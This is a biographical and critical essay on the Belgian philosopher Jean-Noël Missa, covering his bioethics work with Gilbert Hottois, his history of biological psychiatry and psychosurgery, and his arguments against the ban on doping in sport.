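# Jean-Noël Missa: Belgian philosopher of medicine and bioethics

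## Missa's career in Brussels and his work with Gilbert Hottois

Jean-Noël Missa is a Belgian physician and philosopher at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), the French-speaking secular university in Brussels. He has written about the relation between mind and brain, the history of psychiatric treatment, and the use of medicine on people who are not ill. His work on this last subject covers doping in sport and transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change human beings beyond their current biological limits. He has published mostly in French, though *Philosophie du dopage* (2011), which he edited with Pascal Nouvel, also came out in Japanese.

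Missa is worth reading mainly because he came to the debate over improving healthy people with drugs or surgery after years of studying what doctors had done to their patients' brains. Other philosophers in this debate often begin from human nature or human dignity. On doping, he questions the prohibition itself. For much of his career he worked with Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019), a ULB philosopher and one of Belgium's pioneers in bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. The centre Missa came to direct and several of the books he edited originated with Hottois.

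### Training and posts

Missa has degrees in medicine and philosophy, and the author note to a 2013 article lists him as a physician and doctor of philosophy. It is harder to establish when he took the degrees and what his doctorate was about. His entry in ULB's research inventory, *MISSA Jean-Noël*, gives neither. The thesis may have been close in subject to his first book as sole author, *L'esprit-cerveau* (1993), on the philosophy of mind in the light of neuroscience, but this is a guess.

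Missa's earliest book in *Cyborg Bibliothèque*, the publication list of the ULB's bioethics centre (CRIB), is a 1991 collection on the philosophy of mind and the brain sciences, which he edited and to which the philosopher Isabelle Stengers contributed. His conference papers on the same list move from the brain to medical ethics. In 1992 he spoke in Montpellier on the brain, the computer and models of consciousness. In 1994 he spoke in Paris on informed consent in brain surgery, and in 1995 on the ethics of psychosurgery (operations on the brain to treat mental illness) and its situation in Belgium. In 1997 he addressed the first colloquium of Belgium's national bioethics committee on the philosophical status of the human embryo in vitro. Brain surgery seems to have led him from one field to the other, since it quickly raises the question of patient consent for someone trained in neuroscience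 and philosophy of mind.

In 2000 Missa and Edwin Zaccaï edited *Le principe de précaution*, a book on the precautionary principle. Its list of authors describes Missa as a *chargé de cours* (lecturer) at the ULB, a researcher of the FNRS and co-director of the bioethics centre. The FNRS is the research fund of French-speaking Belgium, which pays career researchers based at universities. Missa (2004), *Le soi ou l’illusion d’une conscience unifiée*, an article on the self, still gives both the ULB's Faculty of Philosophy and Letters and the FNRS as his affiliations. University of Liege's *J.‑N. Missa* (2008), a page of that university's 2007–08 programme, lists him as in charge of a course on the history and philosophy of biomedical science and technology, but this does not show that he had a post in Liège.

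An author's note from 2013 still lists Missa as co-director of the centre. Another, from 2015, describes him as a research director of the FNRS (one of its senior grades), a professor at the ULB and a member of the Académie royale de Belgique. In 2022 the Academy's review, *La Thérésienne*, listed him as a *membre titulaire*, or full member.

His teaching has closely followed his research. In 2024 he coordinated ULB's French-language research seminar *Histoire, éthique et philosophie des sciences biomédicales*, whose topics change each year and may include the history of biological psychiatry, the history of neuroscience, and medicine and enhancement. He also writes on doping, and ULB lists him in its interdisciplinary institute for sports research, where philosophers and social scientists work alongside specialists in sports medicine, rehabilitation and high-level performance.

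It is unclear whether Missa still held his post in 2026. In January of that year the ULB still listed him as in charge of the bioethics centre, but its list of the centre's members also includes Hottois, who died in 2019, so these records are a poor guide to who works there now. Each year the university publishes tributes to professors who become honorary, as they usually do on retiring. Missa is not among those from his faculty in the tributes for 2022–23, from ULB (2023), or in the following year's, to which Bingen (2024) contributed. His absence makes it less likely that he retired before the autumn of 2024, but doesn't show whether he has retired since. He was still publishing in 2024, when his chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence appeared in Côte d'Ivoire.

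### Hottois and the idea of technoscience

Most of what follows about Hottois comes from the eulogy that Missa read to the Academy on 13 June 2022. Missa was his friend and co-editor, so the eulogy's superlatives are probably somewhat overstated, but it draws on Hottois's unpublished autobiographical notes and clearly explains how his ideas developed.

Hottois entered the ULB in 1963, at seventeen, to study Romance philology, and then turned to philosophy. In *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois*, Missa (2022) writes that Hottois defended his doctoral thesis in 1976 under Jean Paumen. The thesis criticized what Hottois called the inflation of language in contemporary philosophy. He thought the leading philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s treated signs and symbols as their whole subject, and so had nothing to say about technology, which was changing human life without passing through language. He restated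 the case in *Le signe et la technique* (1984), with a preface by Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society. The book made him known abroad.

Hottois used the word "technoscience" for science and technology as one activity that changes the world, and people, rather than only describing them. This differs from the older picture, in which scientists first find out how things are and engineers then apply the findings. Hottois put the operation at the centre because a technique acts on its object, which may be a human being, whereas a symbol is interpreted. Missa credits him with coining the word in the 1970s and traces its first use in his work to a sentence of the 1976 thesis, where "techno-science" is what philosophy has excluded.

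Hottois saw early that this idea poses a problem for ethics. If people carry out everything technique permits, they may rebuild the human species, and the resulting beings might have no moral experience, or none that we would recognise. Our moral categories come from inside the human form of life, and in 1984 Hottois doubted that we could use them to judge a change that leads out of it.

Within two years Hottois had nonetheless begun to build an institution for bioethics. Missa explains the turn by pointing to Hottois's second, smaller book of 1984, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*. The first book is about what will have become of humanity in a million years, a theoretical question. The second is about what we are going to make of the human being, which calls for practical answers soon. Missa adds that a philosopher has a duty to reflect on the development of science and technology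 and try to accompany it, however dark the diagnosis.

The distinction removes much of the difficulty. A committee deciding whether a patient gave proper consent is dealing with existing people who share its moral vocabulary, so the doubt about the far future does not apply. The distinction helps less when present choices could permanently alter people. For such questions, Hottois preferred what Missa calls pragmatic consensus, which means accepting that technoscience will change people and society, then negotiating the changes to minimize suffering and maximize chances to flourish. But suffering and flourishing are themselves standards from within human life. If the 1984 argument is sound, they too should stop applying at some point as these changes proceed, and Hottois's procedure does not specify where.

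### The bioethics centre

According to Missa, Hottois turned to bioethics after a request from Wivina Demeester, the Belgian state secretary for public health and disability policy. Demeester was planning a national conference for 1987 on bioethics in the 1990s, and wanted speakers from the country's different ideological and religious currents and language communities. At that time, only the Catholic universities in Belgium had done sustained work on bioethics, so she needed a secular figure and asked Hottois. He accepted because he saw bioethics as one part of the philosophy of technology.

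Hottois then founded the Centre de recherches interdisciplinaires en bioéthique (CRIB) with the biologist Charles Susanne. Missa dates its foundation to 1986, the ULB to 1987. A delay between the founders' decision and the university's recognition of the centre would explain the difference, but neither source explains it. In 1988 Hottois and Susanne published the collection *Bioéthique et libre-examen*. *Libre-examen*, or free inquiry, is the ULB's own principle that no authority or dogma may settle a question in advance. The ULB places CRIB in that tradition by describing its approach as "pluralistic and free-thinking".

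According to the ULB, CRIB's field covers medical ethics, the history and philosophy of medicine, environmental ethics, and the ethics of genetics, biotechnology and neuroscience. The centre contributes to the university's master's degree in ethics, keeps a library and a database, and has worked closely with the national bioethics committee, the Comité consultatif de bioéthique. Hottois sat on that committee from 1996 to 2010 and was also a member of the group that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies. The ULB's list of the centre's research projects includes a critical inventory of bioethics resources around the world, a study of the methods of bioethics and an analysis of the ethics of European research policy. The ULB also describes a discussion group on philosophy and bioethics under the FNRS, whose task is to clarify and compare the field's main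 methods and themes.

Two collections that Missa edited with Susanne give an idea of how the centre worked. In both, people with first-hand knowledge of a practice described the problems it raised, alongside contributions from philosophers. *Le devoir d'expérimenter* ("The duty to experiment"), published in 1996, deals with the philosophy, ethics and law of biomedical research. Jean-Louis Vincent wrote the chapter on clinical studies with intensive-care patients, Yvon Englert the one on experiments in human reproduction, and Susanne the one on the controversies over animal experiments. All three were members of CRIB. The second collection, published in 1999, covers eugenics from state programmes to private choices. In it, Englert wrote about egg and sperm donation, and Hottois about where eugenics begins and ends.

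### The *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique*

Hottois and Missa's largest joint work in these years was a reference work, the *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique*, published by De Boeck in Brussels. Hottois had edited an earlier one with Marie-Hélène Parizeau in 1993, *Les mots de la bioéthique*, an encyclopaedic vocabulary that appeared in Brussels and Montreal. The "new" in the later title presumably refers to this earlier book.

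The sources give both 2001 and 2002 as the encyclopaedia's date, but 2001 is better supported. In his eulogy, Missa gives 2002 in the body and 2001 in a footnote. CRIB has a record for each year, but its records of single entries, including those on demography, double effect and ecoterrorism, are all dated 2001.

The ULB describes the project as a pluralist and multidisciplinary encyclopaedia with 120 international collaborators, and paid for it from its basic institutional funds. The subtitle names medicine, the environment and biotechnology, and the entries reflect that range. Baudouin Decharneux wrote the entry on double effect, an old rule of moral theology under which it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend. The rule still comes up when doctors give a dying patient painkillers that may shorten life. A few dozen pages later, Pascal Chabot wrote about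 ecoterrorism. The work was also large, reaching only "Éco-" by page 354.

There is no record of how Hottois and Missa divided the work. Some of CRIB's entries for the book list them as the only editors, but the fullest also lists Susanne, Marie-Geneviève Pinsart and Chabot, so it would be wrong to treat the book as the work of two people. Nothing in these entries supports the idea that Missa, a physician, handled the medicine and Hottois the philosophy.

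A book that Missa edited at about the same time shows what he could mean by "pluralist" in practice. For *Le principe de précaution*, he and Zaccaï brought together a toxicologist who handled public affairs for the chemical company Solvay, a Green member of the European Parliament, a European Commission official, a climatologist, a specialist in environmental law and several philosophers. The contributors had opposed interests in how strictly governments should apply precaution. Including them all has an obvious merit in a country where religious and secular institutions had long worked apart, since no camp can complain of being left out. But it doesn't establish who is right, and a reader who wants to know what Missa himself thinks has to go to the books and articles he wrote alone.

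The two men kept working together until Hottois's death. Hottois contributed a chapter on science fiction and the philosophical imagination to the volume on enhancement that Missa and Laurence Perbal edited in 2009. In April 2011 the ULB held a three-day conference in Hottois's honour on philosophers and the future, and Missa and Perbal published the papers in 2012. All three then edited an encyclopaedia of transhumanism and posthumanism, which appeared in 2015.

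Since 2019 Missa has become one of the main interpreters of his colleague's work. He wrote introductions to a study of Hottois's idea of technoscience, in 2021, and to Hottois's posthumous book on science fiction, in 2022. In the eulogy, Missa argues that everything Hottois wrote concerns a single theme, the long-term transformation of the human being by technoscience. On that reading, Hottois's work on bioethics was an interval between his 1976 thesis and his late books on transhumanism. Hottois's own notes partly support this reading, since he traced his very liberal and undogmatic approach to bioethics back to the science fiction he had read as a boy. But the interval lasted nearly two decades, during which he founded the centre and edited the encyclopaedia through which he and Missa worked together.

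## The works on mind, brain and psychiatric treatment

### The mind-body problem and *L'esprit-cerveau*

Missa approached the mind-body problem through people whose minds had changed after an injury or an operation. The problem is to explain how a person's thoughts and feelings are related to what happens in the brain. Its classic form comes from Descartes, who described the body as a machine that takes up space and the mind as a thinking thing that does not. He then had to explain how two such different things could make up one person.

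Missa's chapter in *Philosophie de l'esprit et sciences du cerveau*, a collection he edited in 1991, was about split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows an apple to the right hemisphere and a comb to the left, the right perceives only the apple and the left only the comb. Yet most of these patients behave normally in everyday life. The problem is whether one body then houses two minds, and Mottard (1993), in a review of the collection, thought Missa put it admirably. Missa sought an answer by discussing the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who wanted to preserve the unity of consciousness, and others such as the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. The collection's contributors disagreed at least as widely. Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene offered neuronal models of thought,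 two psychologists defended a level of explanation that biology could not replace, and Isabelle Stengers criticized the neurobiological approach altogether.

*L'esprit-cerveau: La philosophie de l'esprit à la lumière des neurosciences* followed in 1993, published by Vrin in Paris. St-Georges (1998) reviewed it in a Quebec journal of theology and philosophy. The main title means "the mind-brain", a compound Missa also uses in his 2004 article on the self. That article is a good guide to the position he reached in the book, though he may have changed his mind on some points in the intervening eleven years.

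Missa describes two ways in which scientists have dealt with consciousness, which they can hardly observe from outside. Behaviourists left it out, treating the brain as a black box and studying only stimuli and responses. Identity theorists held that the mind is the brain. American and Australian philosophers revived this old idea in the 1950s, and neuroscientists have since turned it into slogans. Changeux wrote that man is neuronal, and Joseph LeDoux that the self is synaptic. Missa prefers a variant, the double-aspect theory, which holds that the mental and the neural are one thing that the subject knows from the inside and the scientist from the outside. On this view, one can agree with Changeux as long as one accepts that no outside description can replace the inside view.

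This is a moderate position, but if the outside description always leaves something out, even a finished neuroscience would not fully describe the mind. A stricter identity theorist could object that Missa rejects Descartes's second substance but brings it back as a second aspect. Missa also does not explain in the article why some brain processes have an inside view while others, such as those that regulate breathing, have none.

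Missa uses neuroscience mainly against the everyday idea of a single self. Damage to the prefrontal cortex altered the character of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker. The epileptic patient H.M. lost the ability to form lasting memories after the surgeon William Scoville removed part of his temporal lobes. Philosophers usually cite H.M. for what scientists learned about memory from him. Missa adds that Scoville had misjudged the risks and that he also operated on schizophrenic patients, now forgotten, who were left with amnesia as well as psychosis.

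Some scientists concluded from the split-brain experiments that everyone has many selves. Gazzaniga divided the normal brain into hundreds or even thousands of modules, and the psychologist J. L. Bradshaw suggested that each of us may be a mosaic of selves. Missa thinks this goes too far. The systems for emotion, memory and reasoning overlap in the brain, so it makes little sense to call each one a self. He considers the idea close to that of Franz Joseph Gall, who assigned 27 innate faculties to separate patches of cortex. Missa sides with Patricia Churchland, who compared counting centres of consciousness to counting angels, and with Thomas Nagel, who held that the unity of a mind is only a matter of how well its parts coordinate. Missa concludes that the self exists as an impression, but that the unity of consciousness is an illusion the brain produces in the mind.

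In a postscript to Missa's article, the Montreal philosopher Luc Faucher accepts that there is no single self but prefers a later proposal by Churchland. She redefines the self as a set of capacities by which the brain represents its own body, plans and states, and researchers can study these capacities one by one. When someone reaches for a glass, for example, the brain predicts the result of the movement and compares it with sensory feedback. If the comparison fails, as some researchers suppose it does in schizophrenia, the person may feel that an outside force is moving the arm.

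Faucher has the stronger argument in this exchange. Missa ends by asking whether it isn't futile to search neural networks for something that is only a subjective illusion, but if the brain produces that illusion, the networks are the obvious place to find out how.

### The treatments in *Naissance de la psychiatrie biologique*

By 2004 Missa had been writing about operations like Scoville's for years. In *La psychochirurgie* (1997), he told the history of psychosurgery from 1935 to 1954, describing it in the subtitle as an "experimental practice". A second part continued the history to 1997. His book *Naissance de la psychiatrie biologique* ("The birth of biological psychiatry"; Presses universitaires de France, 2006) covers the treatment of mental illness in the twentieth century more broadly.

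Benoît Majerus (2008), a historian then in the same faculty as Missa, reviewed the book with four others in *Revisiting psychiatry in twentieth-century Europe*. He was interested in how Missa combined the international history of these treatments with that of one large Brussels hospital, the Titeca Institute, where Missa read patients' files and interviewed nurses and doctors. Missa begins with the asylums of the late nineteenth century, which mostly kept patients in custody and had little hope of curing them. He then distinguishes three periods: fever therapy before 1935, shock therapies from 1935 to 1952, and drugs from 1952.

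The Viennese psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg developed fever therapy. From 1917 he infected patients with malaria because he believed that a high fever could halt general paralysis, a fatal brain disease caused by syphilis. The treatment killed 5–10% of patients. He received psychiatry's first Nobel Prize for it in 1927, and no other biological treatment rivalled it until the 1930s. In *L'évolution de la psychiatrie américaine des années cinquante*, a history that draws on Missa's book, Barbara (2019) credits the therapy with some effect on general paralysis. Doctors gave up the therapy once they had penicillin.

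Barbara dates the next treatment, Manfred Sakel's insulin coma, to 1927. Doctors injected enough insulin to make the patient's blood sugar collapse and cause a coma, which they then ended with sugar. Psychiatrists had thought schizophrenia incurable, and the apparent successes made them hope they would soon understand its cause as well. Patients needed constant attention. Majerus recounts from the book that two nurses at the Titeca Institute had a small apartment between the insulin wards, and that their children played on the ward. The nurses supervised the comas because they had far more experience with them than the doctors.

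In 1934 Ladislas Meduna began inducing seizures with cardiazol, a stimulant drug. He believed that epilepsy and schizophrenia tended to exclude each other, so a convulsion might eliminate the psychosis. Four years later Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini induced convulsions with an electric current, and electroshock gradually replaced cardiazol. Psychiatrists continued to use seizures without knowing why they seemed to help.

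### Psychosurgery and the first antipsychotic drug

Psychosurgery shows how little evidence a new treatment needed. In their history of lobotomy, Terrier, Leveque and Amelot (2017) trace the idea to a 1934 report on a single chimpanzee. After an operation on the animal's frontal lobes, the physiologist Carlyle Jacobsen could no longer induce even an experimental neurosis in it, and it seemed to have joined a "happiness cult". The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz wanted the same relief for psychiatric patients. He theorized that their obsessive thoughts ran along fixed nerve connections, which a surgeon could cut. He supervised about twenty operations in Lisbon and presented the results in Paris in 1936.

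Other countries took up the operation as a last resort for agitated or severely depressed patients in institutions. According to *The History of Psychosurgery*, the Americans Walter Freeman and James Watts adopted it with enthusiasm. In a later version, which took only a few minutes, Freeman stunned the patient with electroshock, then pushed an instrument like an ice pick through the thin bone of the eye socket. The patient could go home the same day. Freeman performed more than three thousand operations. Later patients were younger and less ill, and some were children. Moniz received the Nobel Prize in 1949.

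Majerus reports that Missa uses "subjective efficiency" to explain why doctors accepted such risks, both for lobotomy and for the shock therapies. The phrase presumably means that the treatment looked effective to the people giving it. For example, a patient who had shouted for years but sat quietly after a lobotomy would have seemed better to the ward staff, whatever else the patient had lost.

Lobotomy declined quickly in the 1950s as psychiatric drugs arrived, but psychosurgery continued. Missa's second article of 1997 deals with stereotactic surgery, in which the surgeon uses coordinates to guide a fine instrument to a small target.

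Psychiatrists began using chlorpromazine, the first of the new drugs, in 1952. Brussels hospitals knew it as Largactil. Reserpine and haloperidol followed. In Missa's account, none of these drugs came from a better understanding of the brain or of mental illness. The Titeca Institute took some years to adopt them and did not completely abandon shock therapies until the end of the 1970s. Missa concludes, with some disillusionment, that although new products reach the market every year, psychiatrists still mostly manage symptoms and their practice has changed little since the 1950s.

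### Did theory follow practice?

Missa generalises from these cases in what Majerus calls a defence of "therapeutic empiricism". Doctors tried a treatment, kept it if it seemed to work, and looked for the explanation later. Missa regards this as one of the ways science advances.

The thesis needs qualification. Meduna and Moniz both had theories before they treated anyone, though the theories were poor and their methods spread because patients appeared to improve. General paralysis is a more serious exception. Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in patients' brains in 1913, so when penicillin proved effective against syphilis in 1943, doctors had good reason to expect it to work against general paralysis too. This is the only illness in this history whose cause doctors knew, and the only one they learned to stop reliably. That is a strong argument for theory, although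 it rests on a single case.

Barbara gives more weight to laboratory research. The American psychiatrists he describes at first behaved much as Missa's thesis would predict. In 1942 Edwin Gildea argued that the striking but short-lived relief from insulin, cardiazol and electric shock should lead psychiatrists to study the chemistry of the brain. By the end of the decade, psychiatrists had largely lost hope that shock treatments would reveal the causes of mental illness, and research became an aim in itself. The Society of Biological Psychiatry, founded in 1945, admitted only people doing biological research related to psychiatry, and the National Institute of Mental Health followed in 1949. In Barbara's account, modern biological psychiatry grew out of such institutions. This doesn't undermine Missa's explanation of where the treatments came from, but a history of wards and cures leaves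 out much of how the discipline formed.

Majerus has a different objection. Missa had attacked historians who follow Michel Foucault for treating psychiatry mainly as a means of discipline and forgetting that it is also a science that tries to cure people. Majerus replies that Missa sometimes returns to the older kind of history, in which medicine progresses steadily towards the present, and that patients hardly appear except as material for the doctors. He quotes Missa's remark on malaria therapy that "the doctors had the courage to let the patients take risks", and points out that the patients had no say. He also doubts that the wish to cure alone explains the doctors' enthusiasm, since psychiatrists had a low standing in medicine and these treatments promised to raise it. *The biologization of mental disorders* supports him here, describing how shock treatments helped to make psychiatry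 more professional.

Majerus later wrote the kind of history he had found missing from Missa's book, using the files of another Brussels hospital, the Institute of Psychiatry at Brugmann. Majerus (2010) found that Largactil did not suddenly change treatment there. Doctors added it to the treatments they already had and were slow to work out what it was for. One patient complained in a letter that they had "stuffed" him with the foul pills and that he could barely put two ideas together.

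In *Parmi les fous*, Majerus (2013) follows Françoise S., a 65-year-old seamstress whom the police brought to the hospital in October 1963 after her neighbours complained of noise at night. Nurses gave her two antipsychotics that day. She stayed 37 days, calmed down, and gained more than five kilos in a month. On her ward, the drugs women received had little to do with their diagnoses.

These files show why the patients' absence weakens Missa's argument as well as its tone. If doctors relied on their own impression that a treatment worked, the patients' experience is an obvious check on it. Still, Missa was right to ask whether the treatments worked. The historian Guillemain (2024) says that historians long neglected this question and left it to doctors. In the 2008 review, Majerus too quickly takes the rapid disappearance of the older methods as a sign that they had worked poorly. A hospital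 may drop a treatment simply because a pill is easier to give. The older methods also didn't all disappear so fast, since another woman on Françoise S.'s ward was receiving electroshock in 1963.

### From psychiatry to enhancement

Missa remained interested in psychiatry after he began writing about enhancement. He spoke on psychiatry at an expert meeting in Brussels with Anne Fagot-Largeault, a French philosopher and psychiatrist (Missa, 2014). He does not seem to have explained how one subject led him to the other, so any link between them is an inference.

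His conclusion about drugs is the most likely link to enhancement. If a drug relieves symptoms without correcting a known defect, its effects need not be limited to the sick. Other writers on the history of these treatments have made a similar connection. Moutaud's *Mieux vaut prévenir (la société) pour guérir (les malades)*, a commentary on a book about psychosurgery, describes surgery as a test of what can be done to human beings to treat or "improve" them. Barbara's *History of Psychopharmacology* uses the subtitle "From Functional Restitution to Functional Enhancement". Missa's history also gives a reason for caution, since a healthy person who feels sharper after taking a stimulant may be as mistaken about its benefits as doctors were about those of lobotomy.

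## Enhancement medicine and the argument over doping

### Treatments that pass to the healthy

By 2009 Missa was working on what he calls *médecine d'amélioration*, or enhancement medicine, the use of medical means to improve the abilities of healthy people. He and Laurence Perbal wrote the introduction to the collection *« Enhancement ». Ethique et philosophie de la médecine d'amélioration* (2009). At least four of the thirteen chapters that follow are about sport or doping, and Missa's own writing soon turned to these topics too.

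Missa's main claim is that healthy people come to use treatments developed for the sick. He gives several examples in *Biodiversité, philosophie transhumaniste et Avenir de l’homme* (Missa, 2013). Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) to children with attention disorders, but a healthy teenager may take it to do better in an exam. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, but it also keeps healthy people awake for longer. Erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, helps anaemic kidney patients. Endurance athletes started using it because red blood cells carry oxygen to the muscles.

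Prozac is probably his best-known example, but it is a weak one. Missa writes that the psychiatrist Peter Kramer gave this antidepressant to people with no psychiatric disorder to make them feel "better than well". According to *L'amélioration humaine* (Bateman and Gayon, 2012), the patients who described themselves that way were depressive. If so, the drug did more than expected for sick people, which is different from healthy people starting to use it.

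Bateman and Gayon do support the larger point. In 1996, 40% of American prescriptions for growth hormone fell outside its medical indications, and some of the children who took it were only slightly shorter than others. But they call the non-medical use of drugs an old question in medicine. Missa (2011) called enhancement medicine a new medical paradigm, which probably overstates how new it is.

Missa also thinks that the distinction between treatment and enhancement is disappearing. Jérôme Goffette, a philosopher of medicine who contributed to the 2009 collection, disagrees. In *Inquiring into Human Enhancement* (2015), a later collection edited by Bateman, Gayon and colleagues, he argues that treatment and enhancement share means but have different goals, and that improving healthy bodies should become a separate profession. Missa's examples show that the same drugs can be used for both,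 which is not enough to show that the distinction has disappeared. Sport still depends on it, since the authorities exempt athletes who need a banned drug for an illness, which requires someone to decide who is ill.

### Can anyone enforce the ban?

Missa argued against the ban on doping in *Philosophie du dopage* (2011), and at length in *Le sport de compétition, laboratoire de la médecine d’amélioration* (2015), a paper he gave in Bogotá. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which issues the code that most international sports follow, was founded in 1999. Missa treats its policy as a social experiment of nearly fifteen years, so he probably wrote much of the paper in about 2013. He judges the experiment by its consequences, mainly for athletes' health and for fairness.

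Missa begins with the enforcement of doping bans. When a test for EPO appeared in 2000, the riders on Lance Armstrong's US Postal team went back to blood transfusions, which were very hard to detect. In the United States, Victor Conte of the Balco laboratory supplied athletes with a steroid unknown to the authorities. He gave them calendars showing which drug to take each day, and had their blood and urine checked privately before competitions. The authorities learned of the steroid only because a coach who had worked with Conte sent them a syringe with traces of it. Missa concludes that the winner is often the best cheat, and that athletes who take nothing are at a disadvantage. The policy has failed by WADA's own standard that athletes should compete on equal terms.

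How badly anti-doping policy has failed depends on how many athletes dope, and Missa's best evidence comes from cycling and athletics. Patrick Laure and Sylvie Allouche, writing in the 2015 collection, put doping at 5 to 15% of adults across all sports, with higher rates at higher levels of competition. Bourg (2026), in *Des jeux augmentés, le sport diminué*, puts abnormal test results at 0 to 2% on average but thinks the great majority of elite athletes use medicine to perform better. That majority includes users of legal products and athletes with medical exemptions, and the claim is based on one doctor's estimate of 99.9%.

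A ban can also do some good even if it catches few people. Conte timed doses partly to keep his athletes' blood values looking normal, which suggests that testing limited how much they could take. Missa doesn't weigh this benefit, although it directly concerns athletes' health.

### Does doping belong to sport?

Under WADA's code, doping is contrary to the spirit of sport. Missa calls this untrue, because competitive sport aims at maximum performance and doping is one way to get it. One of his historical examples is the 1953 Giro d'Italia, where Fausto Coppi asked a teammate to look at the eyes of his rival Hugo Koblet. The teammate reported that Koblet's eyes showed he had taken stimulants. Coppi replied that his own did too, then attacked on the Stelvio pass and won the race. Cyclists began using EPO around 1990, and Missa thinks that for the next two decades it was virtually impossible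 to win the Tour de France without it.

Missa thinks the authorities contradict themselves when they ask athletes to surpass themselves but forbid the means of doing so. In his view, some records are out of reach for a "natural" body, and giving up on records would end competitive sport.

The last step doesn't follow, since a race has a winner however slow the time. The history doesn't settle much either, since footballers have always committed fouls and nobody concludes that referees should allow them. Athletes try for the best performance the rules permit, so a ban on drugs need not be more contradictory than a rule against taking a short cut in a marathon.

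But WADA then needs a reason to exclude drugs in particular, and Missa's argument is stronger here. The code's list of sporting values includes respect for the rules, which can't justify a rule without circularity, and excellence in performance, which drugs may promote. Missa suspects that WADA really wants sport to reward natural gifts. A chapter by the philosopher Pascal Nouvel in the 2015 collection describes a case that makes this view harder to defend. The ski champion Eero Mäntyranta inherited a mutation that had roughly the same effect as EPO injections. He broke no rule, but a rival who injected the hormone to match him would have been cheating. One can still prefer a sport that rewards luck at birth along with hard work, as many spectators seem to, but it is harder to defend that preference as equality, which the code also promises.

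### Privacy, punishment and lost titles

Missa then argues that the ban harms athletes. Under the code as he quotes it, athletes broke the rules if they missed three tests or failed to report their whereabouts three times within 18 months. The tennis player Rafael Nadal complained about having to give his location for an hour every day, and 65 Belgian athletes went to court over their privacy. Missa asks what other profession would accept such treatment.

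The usual defence of surprise tests is that some drugs leave the body quickly, so a test athletes expect is nearly useless. Observers from WADA recommended testing Tour riders at less convenient hours for this reason. This is a good argument for surprise tests, but it does not show that the results justify the intrusion. Missa expected the controls to keep growing, and the time that authorities can keep samples has risen from eight years, the figure he gives, to ten, according to Bourg.

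His complaint about criminalisation is less convincing. A US court sentenced the sprinter Marion Jones to six months in prison for lying to federal investigators, a punishment that WADA's code did not require. Missa also thinks it plausible that the pursuit of the Italian cyclist Marco Pantani after his exclusion from the 1999 Giro was a main cause of his death in 2004. Others blame the drugs, and Missa, who plainly admired Pantani, does little to rule this out.

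Missa is right that sports authorities have been incoherent in revising results after doping cases. Jones lost her gold medal in the 100 metres at the Sydney Olympics, but the Olympic committee refused to give it to the runner-up, whom it also suspected of doping. The Tours de France from 1999 to 2005 have no winner, while Bjarne Riis keeps his 1996 title despite admitting that he used EPO. But consistent penalties would deal with much of the problem without legalising doping.

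### Health and the freedom to refuse

Missa argues that the doping ban, usually defended as a way to protect athletes' health, puts it at risk. He says that most deaths from doping happened when athletes took drugs in secret, usually from carers with no medical training, and that the ban keeps doctors away. He gives no figures for this. He also asks why officials should protect informed adults from risks they choose to run, when cycling is dangerous anyway. Coppi and his rival Gino Bartali each lost a brother to a cycling accident.

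Bourg answers that the drugs themselves are dangerous. He quotes a pharmacist, Marc Kluszczynski, who says that anabolic steroids cause cancer and that amphetamines endanger the heart. A doctor can lower the dose, but a healthy athlete gets no medical benefit to offset the remaining risk. Missa's own history of psychiatry is also a reason for caution about medical supervision, since doctors supervised the malaria treatments and lobotomies it describes.

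Supporters of legalisation reply that doctors would learn far more about doses and dangers if athletes stopped hiding what they took, which is probably true. But once every competitor takes the safe dose, it gives nobody an advantage, and someone will try a higher dose or a drug still in trials. Bourg expects a black market to survive for this reason.

The appeal to free adults is also hard to reconcile with Missa's description of cycling, which, if accurate, means that few riders freely chose to dope. In his account, a young rider first accepted injections of harmless products, which got him used to the needle. Then a teammate recommended a corticoid tablet, and steroids, amphetamines and EPO followed. Almost everyone gave in eventually, because a rider who took nothing suspected that his team would not renew his contract.

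Near the end of the paper, Missa admits that legalisation would extend the same pressure to everyone. He calls this the main defect of a liberal policy, because athletes who don't want to dope would have to start or give up competing. The obvious reply is that clean athletes are already under pressure from rivals who dope in secret.

The case for legalising doping depends on how many athletes already dope. In a peloton where nearly everyone dopes, legalisation would take little from the few clean riders that they haven't already lost, but if one athlete in ten dopes, it would harm the other nine. Missa's argument is therefore much stronger for 1990s cycling than for sport in general. It might support different rules for different sports, though he doesn't argue for them.

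### The policy he proposes

Missa's proposal is modest compared with his criticism of the ban. He favours allowing some forms of enhancement under medical control and calls legalisation an option that sport should examine. He says no solution is fully satisfactory and that one has to choose which bad effects to avoid. He compares the ban to the old rules on amateurism, which sports authorities defended for decades and then gradually gave up in the 1970s.

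Missa doesn't specify which drugs he would permit, at what doses, or who would supervise their use. This is a serious gap, because any limit needs enforcement. If athletes could use EPO up to a safe level, officials would still have to look for those who used more and for drugs that remained illegal, presumably with surprise tests. A cap on the share of red cells in the blood would be simpler to check than a ban on a substance, but Missa reports that riders already kept small centrifuges in their rooms to measure that share, so they would have known how to stay just under the cap.

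Missa has also explored the idea in fiction. In *Biotechnology and the future of sport* (2015), he pretends to have found a manuscript written just after the Brussels Olympics of 2144. Athletes in this future dope legally, and pharmaceutical companies sponsor and coach them. According to Bateman and colleagues, the narrator ends with no doubt that this is progress, but isn't sure he would want his son to become such an athlete. Although Missa criticises the ban, this doubt seems to go further than the drawback he grants in the paper, since the narrator is uneasy about the life of an athlete who accepts enhancement.

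### Gene doping

Missa wonders whether there is a choice to make, because he expects athletes to adopt genetic techniques whatever the rules. His evidence comes mostly from mice. Richard Hanson's team modified mice so that their muscles overproduced PEPCK-C, an enzyme involved in making glucose. On a treadmill moving at 20 metres a minute, these mice ran for up to five hours and covered six kilometres, while ordinary mice stopped after ten minutes and 200 metres. The modified mice consumed 40% more oxygen and produced little lactic acid.

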